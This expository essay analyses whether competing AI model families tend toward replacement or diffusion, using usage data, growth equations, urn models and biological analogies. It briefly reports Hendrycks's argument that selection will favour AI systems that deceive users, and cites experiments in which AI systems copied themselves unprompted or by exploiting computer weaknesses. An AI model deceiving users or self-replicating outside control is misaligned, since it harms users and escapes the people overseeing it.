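# Competition between AI model families for compute and users: wholesale replacement or gradual diffusion

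## What replacement and diffusion mean for model families

A model family is the line of successive AI models that one developer builds and sells. OpenAI has GPT, Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini and the Chinese company Alibaba has Qwen. These are all large language models, which read and write text in small pieces called tokens. Developers also measure and bill usage in tokens. The families compete for users and for compute, the computing power used to train and run models.

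Competition between model families might lead to replacement or diffusion. Replacement means that one family takes nearly all of a contested resource while its rivals dwindle. Some authors call this "takeover", but they don't mean machines taking over from humans. Diffusion means that other developers adopt an improvement that first appeared in one family.

So far, individual models seem to be replaced very quickly, but the companies that make them hardly at all. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one interface. The ten most used models in December 2025 handled about 60 percent of all tokens there, and none of them had existed in February of that year. Models that had dominated the spring, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, had shrunk to almost nothing.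 The companies behind the models were mostly the same as before. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each led the ranking at some point in the year, and Meta, Mistral and Qwen each kept a share between 1 and 10 percent. The number of developers with closed models, meaning models whose parameters stay private, also stayed at ten from April. That count is cumulative, so it shows that no newcomer arrived but not whether anyone left.

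### Two questions and four outcomes

Whether one model family comes to hold most of the compute or users is a separate question from whether improvements stay in the family where they arose. Discussions of this competition often treat the two as one question, which would be justified if copying always kept rivals alive and secrecy always eliminated them. Neither is true in general, so there are four possible outcomes.

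| | Improvements stay where they arose | Rivals take improvements up |
|---|---|---|
| **One family holds nearly everything** | Replacement without diffusion: the leader pulls away and users follow | Replacement with diffusion: rivals match the leader's models and lose their users anyway |
| **Several families keep sizeable shares** | Coexistence without diffusion: each family is best at something different | Coexistence with diffusion: the families grow alike and divide the users |

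Instant photography is a case of replacement without diffusion. Polaroid held the patents on self-developing film. Kodak entered the market in 1976, and a patent ruling forced it out ten years later.

In the video cassette market, by contrast, VHS and Betamax recorders borrowed features from each other, such as hi-fi sound, but Betamax still disappeared. Ma (2026), in *The war between competing AI models*, reports the usual explanation from Adrian Cox, an analyst at Deutsche Bank, that JVC licensed VHS widely and a self-reinforcing ecosystem grew up around it. Betamax could not gain a comparable ecosystem by copying picture and sound features.

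Game consoles show how several products can survive without copying each other. Nintendo keeps its Mario games off Sony's and Microsoft's machines, and all three companies have sold consoles side by side for more than twenty years. Apple and Google copy smartphone features from each other, and neither the iPhone nor Android has driven out the other. Cox expects AI to end up like the smartphone market, but he was writing about competition between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and closed ones. Those categories describe how a model is released, so his forecast applies to competition between GPT and Claude only by analogy.

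Real cases can also fall between the table's columns. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Developers improved most in the categories where they had trailed the leader, and each additional ten points of gap was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. But some differences persisted, with Cohere still doing relatively well in creative writing, for instance, and Anthropic relatively badly in the English category. So the second question probably has no single answer for a whole family, because only some improvements spread.

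### What is replacing what

Replacement can happen at the level of a model version, a family, a developer, or a technique that many families share. Distinguishing these levels resolves much of the puzzle about OpenRouter.

Replacement is routine between versions of the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that new releases of Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, drew their usage, measured in tokens, mainly from older Sonnets. In programming, the top place passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time soon after the release. This is about as fast as replacement gets, and almost no usage moved between families.

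xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 is a more interesting case. In late August 2025 it gained a large share at the expense of Google and Anthropic, but Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate switching away from other models. The two observations fit together if most of the newcomer's tokens came on top of existing use. Google and Anthropic could then keep their volume and still lose share.

Model families and their developers usually succeed or fail together, but a developer can also replace one family with another. Meta continued releasing models under a new name. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, lists Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 and its Muse Spark a year later among the models in its capability index. One developer can also run two families at once, as Google does with Gemini and the open-weight Gemma. An open-weight family could remain in use after its developer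 loses interest in it, since other companies can go on hosting it. Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models that each had at least ten hosting companies.

The transformer is the standard example of one technique replacing another. Before 2017 most of the best language systems were recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Training them was slow because each step had to wait for the one before, and the summary tended to lose information about words far back in the text. In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper by eight researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, introduced the transformer, which does not carry a summary from word to word. Instead, through a mechanism called attention, each position in the text draws information from the other positions available to it, in proportion to weights the network computes.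 During training, the computation for all positions can run at once on the parallel chips that AI developers use, so a developer could train on far more text in the same time.

Transformers almost completely replaced recurrent networks in large language models within a few years, as the design diffused across model families. OpenAI released its first GPT (the T stands for transformer) in June 2018, a year after "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the design, and Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Llama all use modified versions of it. Google, where most of the work took place, gained no lasting monopoly from it. But Google's researchers had published the design in full, so the one-year delay is a poor guide to how fast a technique spreads when its developer keeps it secret.

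### What is scarce

A technique can spread in this way because one developer's use of it does not stop others from using it. Google could build transformers just as well after OpenAI started building them. Compute and attention, by contrast, are what economists call rival goods, because a chip that is training Claude cannot run ChatGPT at the same time, and a person who spends ten minutes with Gemini cannot spend those minutes with another model. Replacement, in the sense of one family holding nearly everything, only makes sense for rival goods.

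At any given moment, the supply of compute is more or less fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the limits on AI chip production in 2025 were advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, and the fast memory itself. When chips are limited in this way, one developer's large order can leave another short. Over a few years, supply can grow. *Data Insights* also puts capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, at four times its level when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

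Attention to AI has grown too. Generative AI websites drew 9.5 billion visits a month in the year to May 2026, up 70 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that six chatbots together had 76 billion sessions across web and mobile apps in September 2026, up 37 percent in a year.

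A model family that loses share may still gain users and revenue every year if the market grows fast enough, because its use is its share multiplied by the total. Suppose a family holds 70 percent of 100 units, and the total then grows to 170 units. If its share drops to 50 percent, its use rises from 70 units to 85. Its use falls below the original 70 units only if its share drops below 70/170, or about 41 percent. Something like this happened to ChatGPT, whose visits edged up during 2026 while its share of web visits to AI assistants fell well below the level of the previous autumn, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026). This is why the definition of replacement requires rivals to dwindle, not just to lose share.

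### Four measures

**Share** is the fraction of a stated resource that one family holds, and it depends heavily on which resource is chosen. Infobae gives ChatGPT 56.4 percent of web browser visits in September 2026. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports an estimate by the marketing agency Graphite that adds mobile apps and puts the figure at 81.4 percent for July to September. Both are based on data from the analytics firm Similarweb. Neither includes the tokens that software developers buy directly, and on OpenRouter the leaders during 2025 were Anthropic, Google and xAI. Visits are also a crude unit because one may be a query of a few seconds or a long working session, as Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* points out.

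If one family were replacing the others, its share would climb towards 100 percent on several of these counts at once, while its rivals' use fell in absolute terms. Even the 81.4 percent figure does not meet that test, since Claude and Gemini were growing quickly over the same period. Stable shares for several families would indicate coexistence. Shares alone cannot show diffusion, because families might keep their shares by copying rivals or by specialising.

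**The effective number** compresses all the shares into one figure. With shares s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, written as fractions, it is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration. Shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and 1/0.38 is about 2.6. Three equal families would give exactly 3, and shares of 90, 5 and 5 percent give about 1.2. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so adding many tiny competitors barely changes the result. The formula gives about 2.6 for the count of web visits above and about 1.5 for the count when apps are included.

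A fall in the effective number towards 1 would indicate replacement, and a steady or rising value would indicate coexistence. Raman and colleagues calculated from token shares that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026, and the effective number of models rose 2.4-fold. The measure ignores which family holds which share. If the family with 50 percent and the family with 20 percent changed places, the effective number would still be 2.6, even though the market would have a new leader.

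**Time at the top** measures how long a model remains the most capable. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into its index and counts the days from the release of a model that outscores all earlier ones until the release of the next model that does. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and the leaders since then have led for a median of about seven weeks. Any increase in the top score counts as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error, so the short leads are somewhat shorter than they would be under a stricter rule.

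The length of a lead also depends on whether we count by model or by developer. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1 for another 98. Counted by developer, these two leads of about three months become one of more than six. Successively longer leads by a single family would be evidence of replacement. Short leads that keep passing between families suggest diffusion, or at least that rivals can reach the same level independently.

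**Copying lag** is the time between an improvement's first appearance in one family and its appearance in a rival family. Nobody outside the companies can observe this directly for most improvements, so researchers instead measure how long a follower takes to reach a capability score that the leader already had. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. In another comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Both figures compare groups of developers rather than families, and neither separates copying from independent discovery.

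A short or shrinking lag suggests diffusion, and a lengthening one suggests that improvements are staying in the families that developed them. A constant lag is harder to interpret because the gap in capability can still grow. The open-weight models' four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on the index. If the frontier, the best capability of any released model, began to rise twice as fast, the same lag would correspond to a gap of about 16 points.

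Whether a follower loses users because of such a gap depends on how many of them need a frontier model. In December 2025, the best model available on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the composite test index that Demirer and colleagues used, while models scoring about 0.6 or less handled nine tenths of the tokens. A developer some months behind could compete for most of that use.

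## When a growth advantage leads to replacement

If one model family keeps growing faster than another, it ends up with almost all of their combined use. Biologists use the same reasoning to calculate how quickly a fitter strain of bacteria takes over a culture. How far this goes depends on how long the faster family keeps its advantage and how closely the two compete for the same users and chips.

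### A constant advantage

Suppose that the use of family A grows at a rate of a per month and the use of family B at a rate of b, with growth compounding continuously. After t months A has multiplied by e^(at) and B by e^(bt), where e is about 2.718. The ratio between them has multiplied by e^(st), where s = a − b is A's growth advantage. If p is A's share of the combined total, the ratio of A to B is p/(1 − p), which statisticians call the odds. Taking natural logarithms gives

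ln(p/(1 − p)) after t months = ln(p/(1 − p)) at the start + s × t.

So the log-odds of A's share rise by s every month. Written in terms of the share itself, this is the replicator equation for two competitors:

dp/dt = s × p × (1 − p).

A's share changes fastest when the two families are equal in size and slowly when either is rare. To go from 10 to 90 percent, A's log-odds have to rise by 4.4, from about −2.2 to +2.2. If s is 0.1, A grows about 10.5 percent a month relative to B, and this rise takes about 44 months. A newcomer with the same advantage also needs two years to get from 1 to 10 percent. If s is 1, A's size relative to B multiplies by 2.7 every month, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4 months.

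In a growing market, B can lose share while its use still grows, and its use falls only once A's share is large enough. If total use grows at a rate of g per month, B's use grows at g − s × p. At the 37 percent a year that EconoTimes reported for chatbot sessions, g is about 0.026. With s at 0.1, B's use would then start to fall once A held more than 26 percent of the market. If the total grew 70 percent a year, as visits to generative AI websites did, that threshold would be about 44 percent. If g were greater than s, B's use would never fall, even as its share approached zero.

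Real growth rates also fluctuate. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, proved a version of the result that allows for random shocks. Over a long period, the log of the ratio between two lineages changes at a rate equal to the difference in their average logarithmic growth. Bad periods weigh heavily in that average. A family that grows 20 percent a month for nine months and then loses half its use ends at 2.58 times its starting size, about the same as a family that grows a steady 10 percent for all ten months, which ends at 2.59 times. This could matter for model families because all the copies of a model share the same parameters and often the same infrastructure, so one failure can affect them all at once.

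Lo and Zhao of MIT define an individual in a population of AI systems as an instance, a fixed quantity of compute that is enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large deployed model therefore counts as several instances, and population size measures compute, not the number of models. A lineage, such as a model family, consists of instances that share a heritable policy, meaning a pattern of behaviour that passes from one version to the next. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year.

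Lo and Zhao also derived a lower limit on the average time a small lineage with the best growth rate takes to overtake a larger one. The limit is the log of the initial size ratio divided by the growth advantage per generation. A lineage a hundredth the size of its rival, with an advantage of 0.1 per generation, would need at least 46 generations on average, or more than eleven years if each generation lasts three months. Few advantages in AI seem likely to last that long.

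### An advantage that rivals copy

B will probably try to adopt whatever makes A grow faster. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from a published model. Suppose that A starts with a growth advantage of s and that B removes a constant fraction of what remains each month, so that the advantage after t months is s × e^(−t/L). L is the mean copying lag. Adding up the advantage over all future months gives

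total gain in log-odds = s × L.

A family that starts at 10 percent then ends up with the following share:

| Starting advantage | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.1 | 11% | 14% | 27% |
| s = 0.5 | 15% | 45% | 98% |
| s = 1 | 23% | 86% | over 99.9% |

A's gain depends on its total advantage summed over time, so the advantage does not have to fade gradually and exponentially. A would gain the same amount if B copied nothing for L months and then everything at once. Four months is also Epoch AI's estimate of how far the open-weight models lag, although users may take longer to respond to a rival's improvement than the developer takes to make it.

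Once B has copied A's advantage, the two grow at the same rate, so A's share stops rising but does not fall. B needs an advantage of its own to win back the users it lost. A market could therefore end in replacement even with diffusion, as the video cassette market did. If s is 1 and rivals copy everything after a lag of four months, their share still falls from 90 percent to 14 percent.

One improvement is rarely enough for replacement, so the outcome depends on who makes the next one. Suppose each improvement gives an advantage of 0.1 per month and rivals copy it after a mean lag of four months, so that it adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the family that made it. If family A makes every improvement, it needs eleven of them to go from a 10 percent share to 90 percent. With a new one every four months, that takes 44 months, the same as with a constant advantage of 0.1, because A keeps making new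 improvements as rivals copy the old ones. If A and B take turns, A repeatedly rises to 14 percent and falls back to 10.

If chance decides which family makes each improvement, the gains cancel less completely than when the families take turns. After 25 improvements, the standard deviation of the net change is 0.4 × √25, or 2. A change of that size would raise a family's share from 10 percent to 45 percent, or lower it to 1.5 percent. So even if two families are equally likely to make each improvement, one could get far ahead by luck alone, though this would take a long time with improvements this small.

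*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, examines what happens when the slower-growing lineage can learn. After a sudden change in conditions, one lineage already has the behaviour that now produces the fastest growth. If the other lineage cannot change, the well-adapted one keeps a constant advantage and takes over, though this may take arbitrarily long if it starts very rare. If the other lineage instead closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in behaviour each generation, selection weakens as the two become alike. The growth a lineage loses is roughly proportional to the square of its gap, so closing 20 percent of the gap removes about 36 percent of the disadvantage. The whole population can then approach the best behaviour without either lineage displacing the other.

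The slower lineage in their model learns from its surroundings rather than from its rival. This usefully extends the copying case, because independent discovery erodes A's advantage just as effectively as imitation does, and secrecy does not prevent it. Raman and colleagues' results from LM Arena give a rough idea of the speed. Developers appear to have closed about half the gap at each release, though some of that is probably regression to the mean in noisy ratings.

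### Families that compete only in part

In the calculations so far, A's advantage does not depend on A's size. But A may grow less easily once it has the users it suits best, and some of B's users may have little interest in A.

The Soviet biologist Georgii Gause tested the equivalent situation with single-celled organisms in the 1930s. *Paramecium aurelia* and *Paramecium caudatum* both thrived when he grew them in separate tubes on the same bacteria. When he put them together, *P. aurelia* survived and *P. caudatum* died out. But *P. caudatum* coexisted with a third species, *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast at the bottom of the tube while *P. caudatum* fed on bacteria higher up. The general rule, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, is that two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely in stable conditions.

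The Lotka-Volterra equations, which the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, show how much difference is enough. For two families with sizes A and B,

dA/dt = r₁ × A × (1 − (A + αB)/K₁)

dB/dt = r₂ × B × (1 − (B + βA)/K₂).

K₁ and K₂ are capacities, the sizes at which each family would stop growing if it had no rival. The coefficient α measures how much a unit of B's use holds back A, compared with a unit of A's own use. β measures the same effect of A on B. A coefficient of 0 means the families do not compete, and a coefficient of 1 means a rival's use holds back a family as much as its own use does.

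The families coexist if each can grow from a very small size while the other is at full capacity. A can do this if K₁ > αK₂, and B can if K₂ > βK₁.

Take capacities of 100 for A and 80 for B, with both coefficients at 0.6. A passes its test because 100 is greater than 48, and B passes because 80 is greater than 60. They settle at

A = (100 − 0.6 × 80)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 81

B = (80 − 0.6 × 100)/(1 − 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 31.

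A has the larger capacity and ends up with 72 percent of the total, but B survives indefinitely. If A's effect on B rises to 0.9, perhaps because A's developer has added the features that B's users valued most, B needs a capacity of more than 90 to survive. It has only 80, so it declines to zero while A rises to 100.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in these conditions, so they affect how quickly the families reach an outcome but not which outcome they reach. A new model could therefore gain users quickly for a few months and then level off without replacing its rivals. Extrapolating its early growth advantage with the replicator equation would wrongly predict replacement.

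If each family limits its rival's growth more than its own, both can fail the test. With both coefficients at 1.3, for example, neither family could grow from a small size against an established rival, and whichever started far enough ahead would win.

In this model, copying can raise B's capacity by making B more useful, but it also raises the coefficients by making the families more alike. Suppose copying raises B's capacity from 80 to 95 and both coefficients to 0.9. The families then coexist, with A at about 76 and B at about 26. If copying raised the coefficients to 0.9 but left B's capacity at 80, B would disappear. A smaller developer that copies the leader's general features while neglecting what made its own models distinctive could end up worse off than if it had not copied at all.

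In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue that AI users' needs differ enough for several kinds of model to survive. They score each model on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, such as rules on where data may be stored, and let each group of users weight the four scores differently. In their example, a regulated European financial firm puts 65 percent of the weight on trust and national requirements combined, while a Silicon Valley start-up puts 75 percent on capability and affordability, so the best model for one may be a poor choice for the other.

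The general argument is plausible, but Baciak and colleagues invented the weights as examples and leave calibration against real data to future work. Their argument also concerns individual models rather than families. One developer could hold both markets by selling a cheap model to the start-up and a carefully audited one to the bank. Different needs protect rival families only where a single developer can't easily meet them all. National requirements may be the best example, since a foreign developer can't give a government independence from foreign suppliers, even by making a special version for it.

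### Sweeps, rival improvements and gene transfer

Replacement and copying have close counterparts in evolution, especially among bacteria, which reproduce by dividing and so pass on their whole genome at once.

In a selective sweep, a bacterium acquires a helpful mutation and its descendants displace the rest of the population. All the other genes in that bacterium spread too, including mildly harmful ones, because they are on the same genome. Something similar would happen if one model family replaced another. If Claude displaced GPT because it was better at programming, everything else about Claude would spread too, including its writing style and weaknesses.

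Two helpful mutations can also arise in different bacteria at about the same time. Neither lineage can easily acquire the other's mutation, so the lineages compete, and one of the mutations is often lost. Biologists call this clonal interference, and it slows sweeps a great deal. Similarly, when several developers improve their models at once, a model family can improve a lot and barely gain share. A family with an advantage of 0.1 over an unimproved rival would go from 10 to 90 percent in 44 months, but if the rival makes a different improvement worth 0.08, the net advantage is only 0.02 and the same change takes about 220 months.

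Many bacteria can also pass genes directly to neighbours that are not their descendants, often on small loops of DNA called plasmids. This horizontal gene transfer is one of the main ways antibiotic resistance spreads. A resistance gene can reach many strains without any single strain taking over. Horizontal transfer also lets one bacterium collect useful genes that arose in different lineages and would otherwise have been lost to clonal interference. The transformer spread through language models by this kind of horizontal transfer.

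The product s × L roughly indicates whether an improvement will spread more like a sweep or more like a transferred gene. A sweep takes a time proportional to 1/s, and copying takes about L. If s × L is much smaller than 1, rivals copy the improvement before the family that developed it has gained much share. If s × L is much larger than 1, that family has mostly taken over by the time rivals catch up, unless it started with an extremely small share. The comparison assumes that rivals can copy the improvement without copying the rest of the family. They can do this easily with a training technique, but it is hard with something like a reputation for reliability.

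### How authors have applied selection to AI

Many authors who apply natural selection to AI mainly ask whether it will make AI systems dangerous, so their arguments must be adapted to apply to competition between families. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He counts imitation as a form of resemblance, and expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones. Selection in his sense can therefore occur even when no company disappears.

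Web browsers, one of his examples, show the difference. Internet Explorer once dominated, helped by Microsoft's control of Windows, but people abandoned it as it became slow and incompatible with newer websites. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022 and moved to a new browser, Edge, built on the same technology as Google's Chrome. Chrome's design came close to replacing all others, but Microsoft stayed in the browser business by adopting it.

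Hendrycks calls it highly improbable that the algorithm of one entirely benevolent company will dominate AI as Google has dominated search. Because this scenario requires benevolence, his judgement isn't a forecast about market share alone. He separately expects many different AI agents, because they can specialise and work in parallel, and because groups of varied systems tend to make better decisions than single ones. But one developer could supply many kinds of agent, so these reasons support a variety of agents more strongly than a variety of model families.

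His main conclusion is that selection will favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, for instance by deceiving their users. If he is right, such traits could spread to every family by imitation, so having several families survive would offer little protection.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two ways selection could operate. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide which AI systems reproduce and set the criteria for success, as farmers do with livestock. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises in an open environment without human control. The growth advantage s reflects what developers, customers and investors want in the first scenario, whereas in the second it would reflect how well AI systems obtain compute and copy themselves.

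Today's competition between GPT, Claude and Gemini belongs to the breeder scenario, and the dispute is mainly about how long that will last. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction, and that the ecosystem scenario is further away than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond in *Reply to Boudry* by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they reached. They concede that this ability did not evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between the two scenarios useful but object that nobody has defined measurable thresholds for it, so regulators could not tell when a system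 had become capable of evolving.

The economist Robin Hanson reached a conclusion much closer to replacement in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines an economy of "ems", software emulations of individual human brains. Today the best lawyer has only so many hours, so an employer who can't hire her hires another one. An em can be copied onto as many computers as are available to run it, so employers can use copies of the best one and have little reason to run the hundredth best. Hanson expects copies of perhaps a few hundred people to make up most of the em population. He calls the copies of one person a clan.

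Hanson's argument depends on running many copies of the best emulated brains, and an AI developer with enough chips can likewise run millions of copies of its best model. But Hanson assumes that people will understand emulated brains too poorly to move a skill from one to another. Competing clans therefore adopt almost nothing from each other, which allows a growth advantage to last. AI developers can adopt each other's techniques, so the lag L is much shorter. Even Hanson's world has hundreds of clans rather than one, because different people are best at different jobs.

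### Designers and investors

AI developers choose their changes deliberately and can see which rival products are succeeding, whereas biological mutations arise regardless of whether they help. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it, and they compare AI development to the domestication of animals. Müller and colleagues accept the difference but find it more worrying. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for random mutations, and Steels calls its potential speed "deeply alarming".

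Deliberate design probably favours coexistence between families on balance. A developer that is losing users can cut its prices or copy the feature that is drawing them away, which a bacterial strain cannot do. This shortens L and makes a constant growth advantage a poor assumption over several years. But the leader also designs its improvements deliberately. If it can find new ones faster than its rivals can copy the old ones, the improvements concentrate in one family, whose advantage persists, as in the case where A makes every improvement.

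A second difference is that bacteria resemble the cells they came from, while a developer can train its next model from scratch with a different recipe. Hendrycks replies that developers still reuse architectures, data and training environments, so new models do resemble old ones. This is enough for selection to work in the broad sense, but a family's growth advantage could still change sharply from one release to the next.

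Investors are a more serious problem for the analogy. A bacterium divides when it has absorbed enough food, so its present success directly determines how many descendants it has. Similarly, in Lo and Zhao's model, each AI instance earns resources, such as revenue and attention, that are used to create more instances. A real developer can also buy compute with borrowed money, investors' money or profits from another business, which it gets because somebody expects the family to do well later. A family with few users can therefore grow quickly for years, and one with many users can run short of compute if its backers lose confidence. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out selection by the organisations that develop and deploy AI.

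Outside money could prevent replacement or speed it up. Suppose A's better product would give it a growth advantage of 0.1 a month. If B's backers pay for enough extra compute and price cuts to raise B's growth by the same amount, the two families' shares stop changing, and B survives as long as the backers keep paying. If investors move their money to whichever family is ahead, A's advantage grows with its share, and replacement comes sooner than the replicator equation predicts. Investors can also fund a developer to build a new family after one fails, which has no equivalent in a culture of bacteria. Meta moved from Llama to Muse Spark within a year, carrying over mainly money, staff and data centres.

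## Whether users tip towards a single family

A family's growth advantage may depend on how many users it already has. If each new user makes the family more attractive to the next, a small early lead can grow until rivals attract almost nobody. Economists call this effect increasing returns to adoption, and say a market tips when the effect makes one product almost totally dominant.

### Arthur's model

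The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of this process. He described it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), a working paper for IIASA, a research institute in Austria, and later in a journal article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order and each choose one permanently. Half of the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

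Suppose that someone who prefers A values it 10 units above B when both have equally many users, and that each existing user of a family adds 0.5 units to its value. Once B leads by more than 20 users, she will choose B. People who prefer B will likewise choose A once A leads by more than 20. Until then everyone follows their own taste, so each choice moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability. The lead eventually reaches 21 in one direction, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 choices, and from then on every newcomer chooses the leader.

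Nobody can predict which technology will win, and the winner may not be the better one. Arthur's examples include the petrol car, which gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily ahead. He thought steam might have done as well or better with the same development.

If extra users make a technology less attractive, newcomers choose whichever has fewer users, and the market stays close to an even split. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. An AI service short of chips could behave similarly if it slows down or limits use when too many people join. Two technologies can also share the market if the benefits of further adoption level off.

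### The urn formula

In a smoother version of the model, a new user picks a family with share x with probability

x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g).

Mathematicians model competition for users as balls thrown into urns, with users as the balls and families as the urns. The chance that a new ball lands in an urn is proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to the power g. If there are two families and one has 60 percent of users, it attracts 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent, of newcomers when g is 2, but only 55 percent when g is 0.5.

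In the first case the family's share rises, which makes the family more attractive to the next newcomer, and the market tips. In the second case its share falls back towards half. If g is exactly 1, newcomers join in proportion to existing shares, so neither outcome is favoured and the effects of early luck persist. If two urns start with one ball each, every division of the balls is equally likely at any later point, as Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher note in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*.

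A market therefore tips only if the leading family attracts users more than in proportion to its share. Someone who copies one randomly chosen acquaintance picks the leading family with probability x, which corresponds to g = 1. Someone who asks three acquaintances and follows the majority picks it with probability 3x² − 2x³, which is 65 percent when the leader has 60 percent of users. That is enough for tipping. Someone who ignores other people's choices corresponds to g = 0.

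Tipping can still be slow, because existing users in the urn model never switch families. Suppose two families start with 60 million and 40 million users and g is 2. Ignoring random fluctuations, the leader has 68 percent of users when the market has doubled and 89 percent when it has grown tenfold, by which time the smaller family has more than doubled its users. If instead a tenth of all users choose again each month by the same formula, the leader goes from 60 to 90 percent in about 24 months without any market growth, and the smaller family shrinks. Easy switching therefore speeds up tipping if g is above 1 and speeds up the return to an even split if g is below 1.

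A better product can overcome a rival's popularity, but this is much harder when g is high. The formula assumes that the two families are equally attractive at equal size. If one is k times as attractive, its odds with each newcomer are multiplied by k. With g at 2, a family with 10 percent of users must be more than 9 times as attractive as its rival to gain share. With g at 0.5, a family that is twice as attractive settles at 80 percent, and its rival keeps 20 percent indefinitely.

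For any constant g above 1, one urn eventually receives every new ball. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, also proved that once there are many balls, an urn with more than half of them will very probably stay ahead. Real markets rarely go that far, and *A Study of the Probability Distribution of the Balls in Bins Process* (2023) notes that they often have more than one very large competitor. One possible reason is that g falls as a market matures, because the ten-millionth user adds less to a product than the ten-thousandth.

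It is hard to estimate g from market shares because a family that has 60 percent of users and attracts 69 percent of newcomers might benefit from its popularity or just have the better product. The mechanisms that could produce increasing returns are therefore better evidence than the shares.

### New users and switching

While a market is growing, families can compete mainly for people who have never used any of them. The marketing scholar Frank Bass modelled this growth in 1969. If F is the fraction of eventual users who have already adopted a product, then

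dF/dt = (p + qF) × (1 − F).

Here p is the rate at which people adopt on their own initiative, and q measures how strongly existing users influence the rest. The last factor is the fraction of people who haven't adopted yet. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38 per year, adoption is fastest after about six years, when 46 percent of people have adopted, and then slows as fewer people are left to adopt. The model covers a product's introduction and growth, as Roman and Bertolotti explain in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), but not its maturity and decline.

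Bass's equation describes the adoption of a whole type of product, so it doesn't specify which family gains from imitation. Someone who watches a colleague use ChatGPT might sign up for ChatGPT, or might just learn that chatbots are useful and open the Gemini app already on her phone. In the second case, one family's popularity also brings users to the others. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a study of app-store data for seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025, found a similar pattern. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little evidence that leading assistants took users directly from each other.

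The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that the researchers warn coexistence between model families could fade as growth slows. When few new users remain, a family can grow quickly only if its existing users use it more or if it takes users from its rivals.

### Network effects between users

A product has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway company, which gains more from a track gauge when more of the railways it connects to use it. Social networks are the usual modern example, because people join the one their friends already use.

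This effect seems weak for language models. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman says he needed to join Facebook if other people were on it, but he can use Claude perfectly well while someone else uses ChatGPT. He also says that AI companies' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect if one company were going to take most of the market, an outcome he considers far from certain.

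Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Contested Ground*, arguing that most generative AI tools serve individuals and don't connect users to each other. Three of the four authors had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust questions about AI, and the fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic. But their factual point is easy to check, since a person can write an essay with Claude and send it to someone who has never used Claude.

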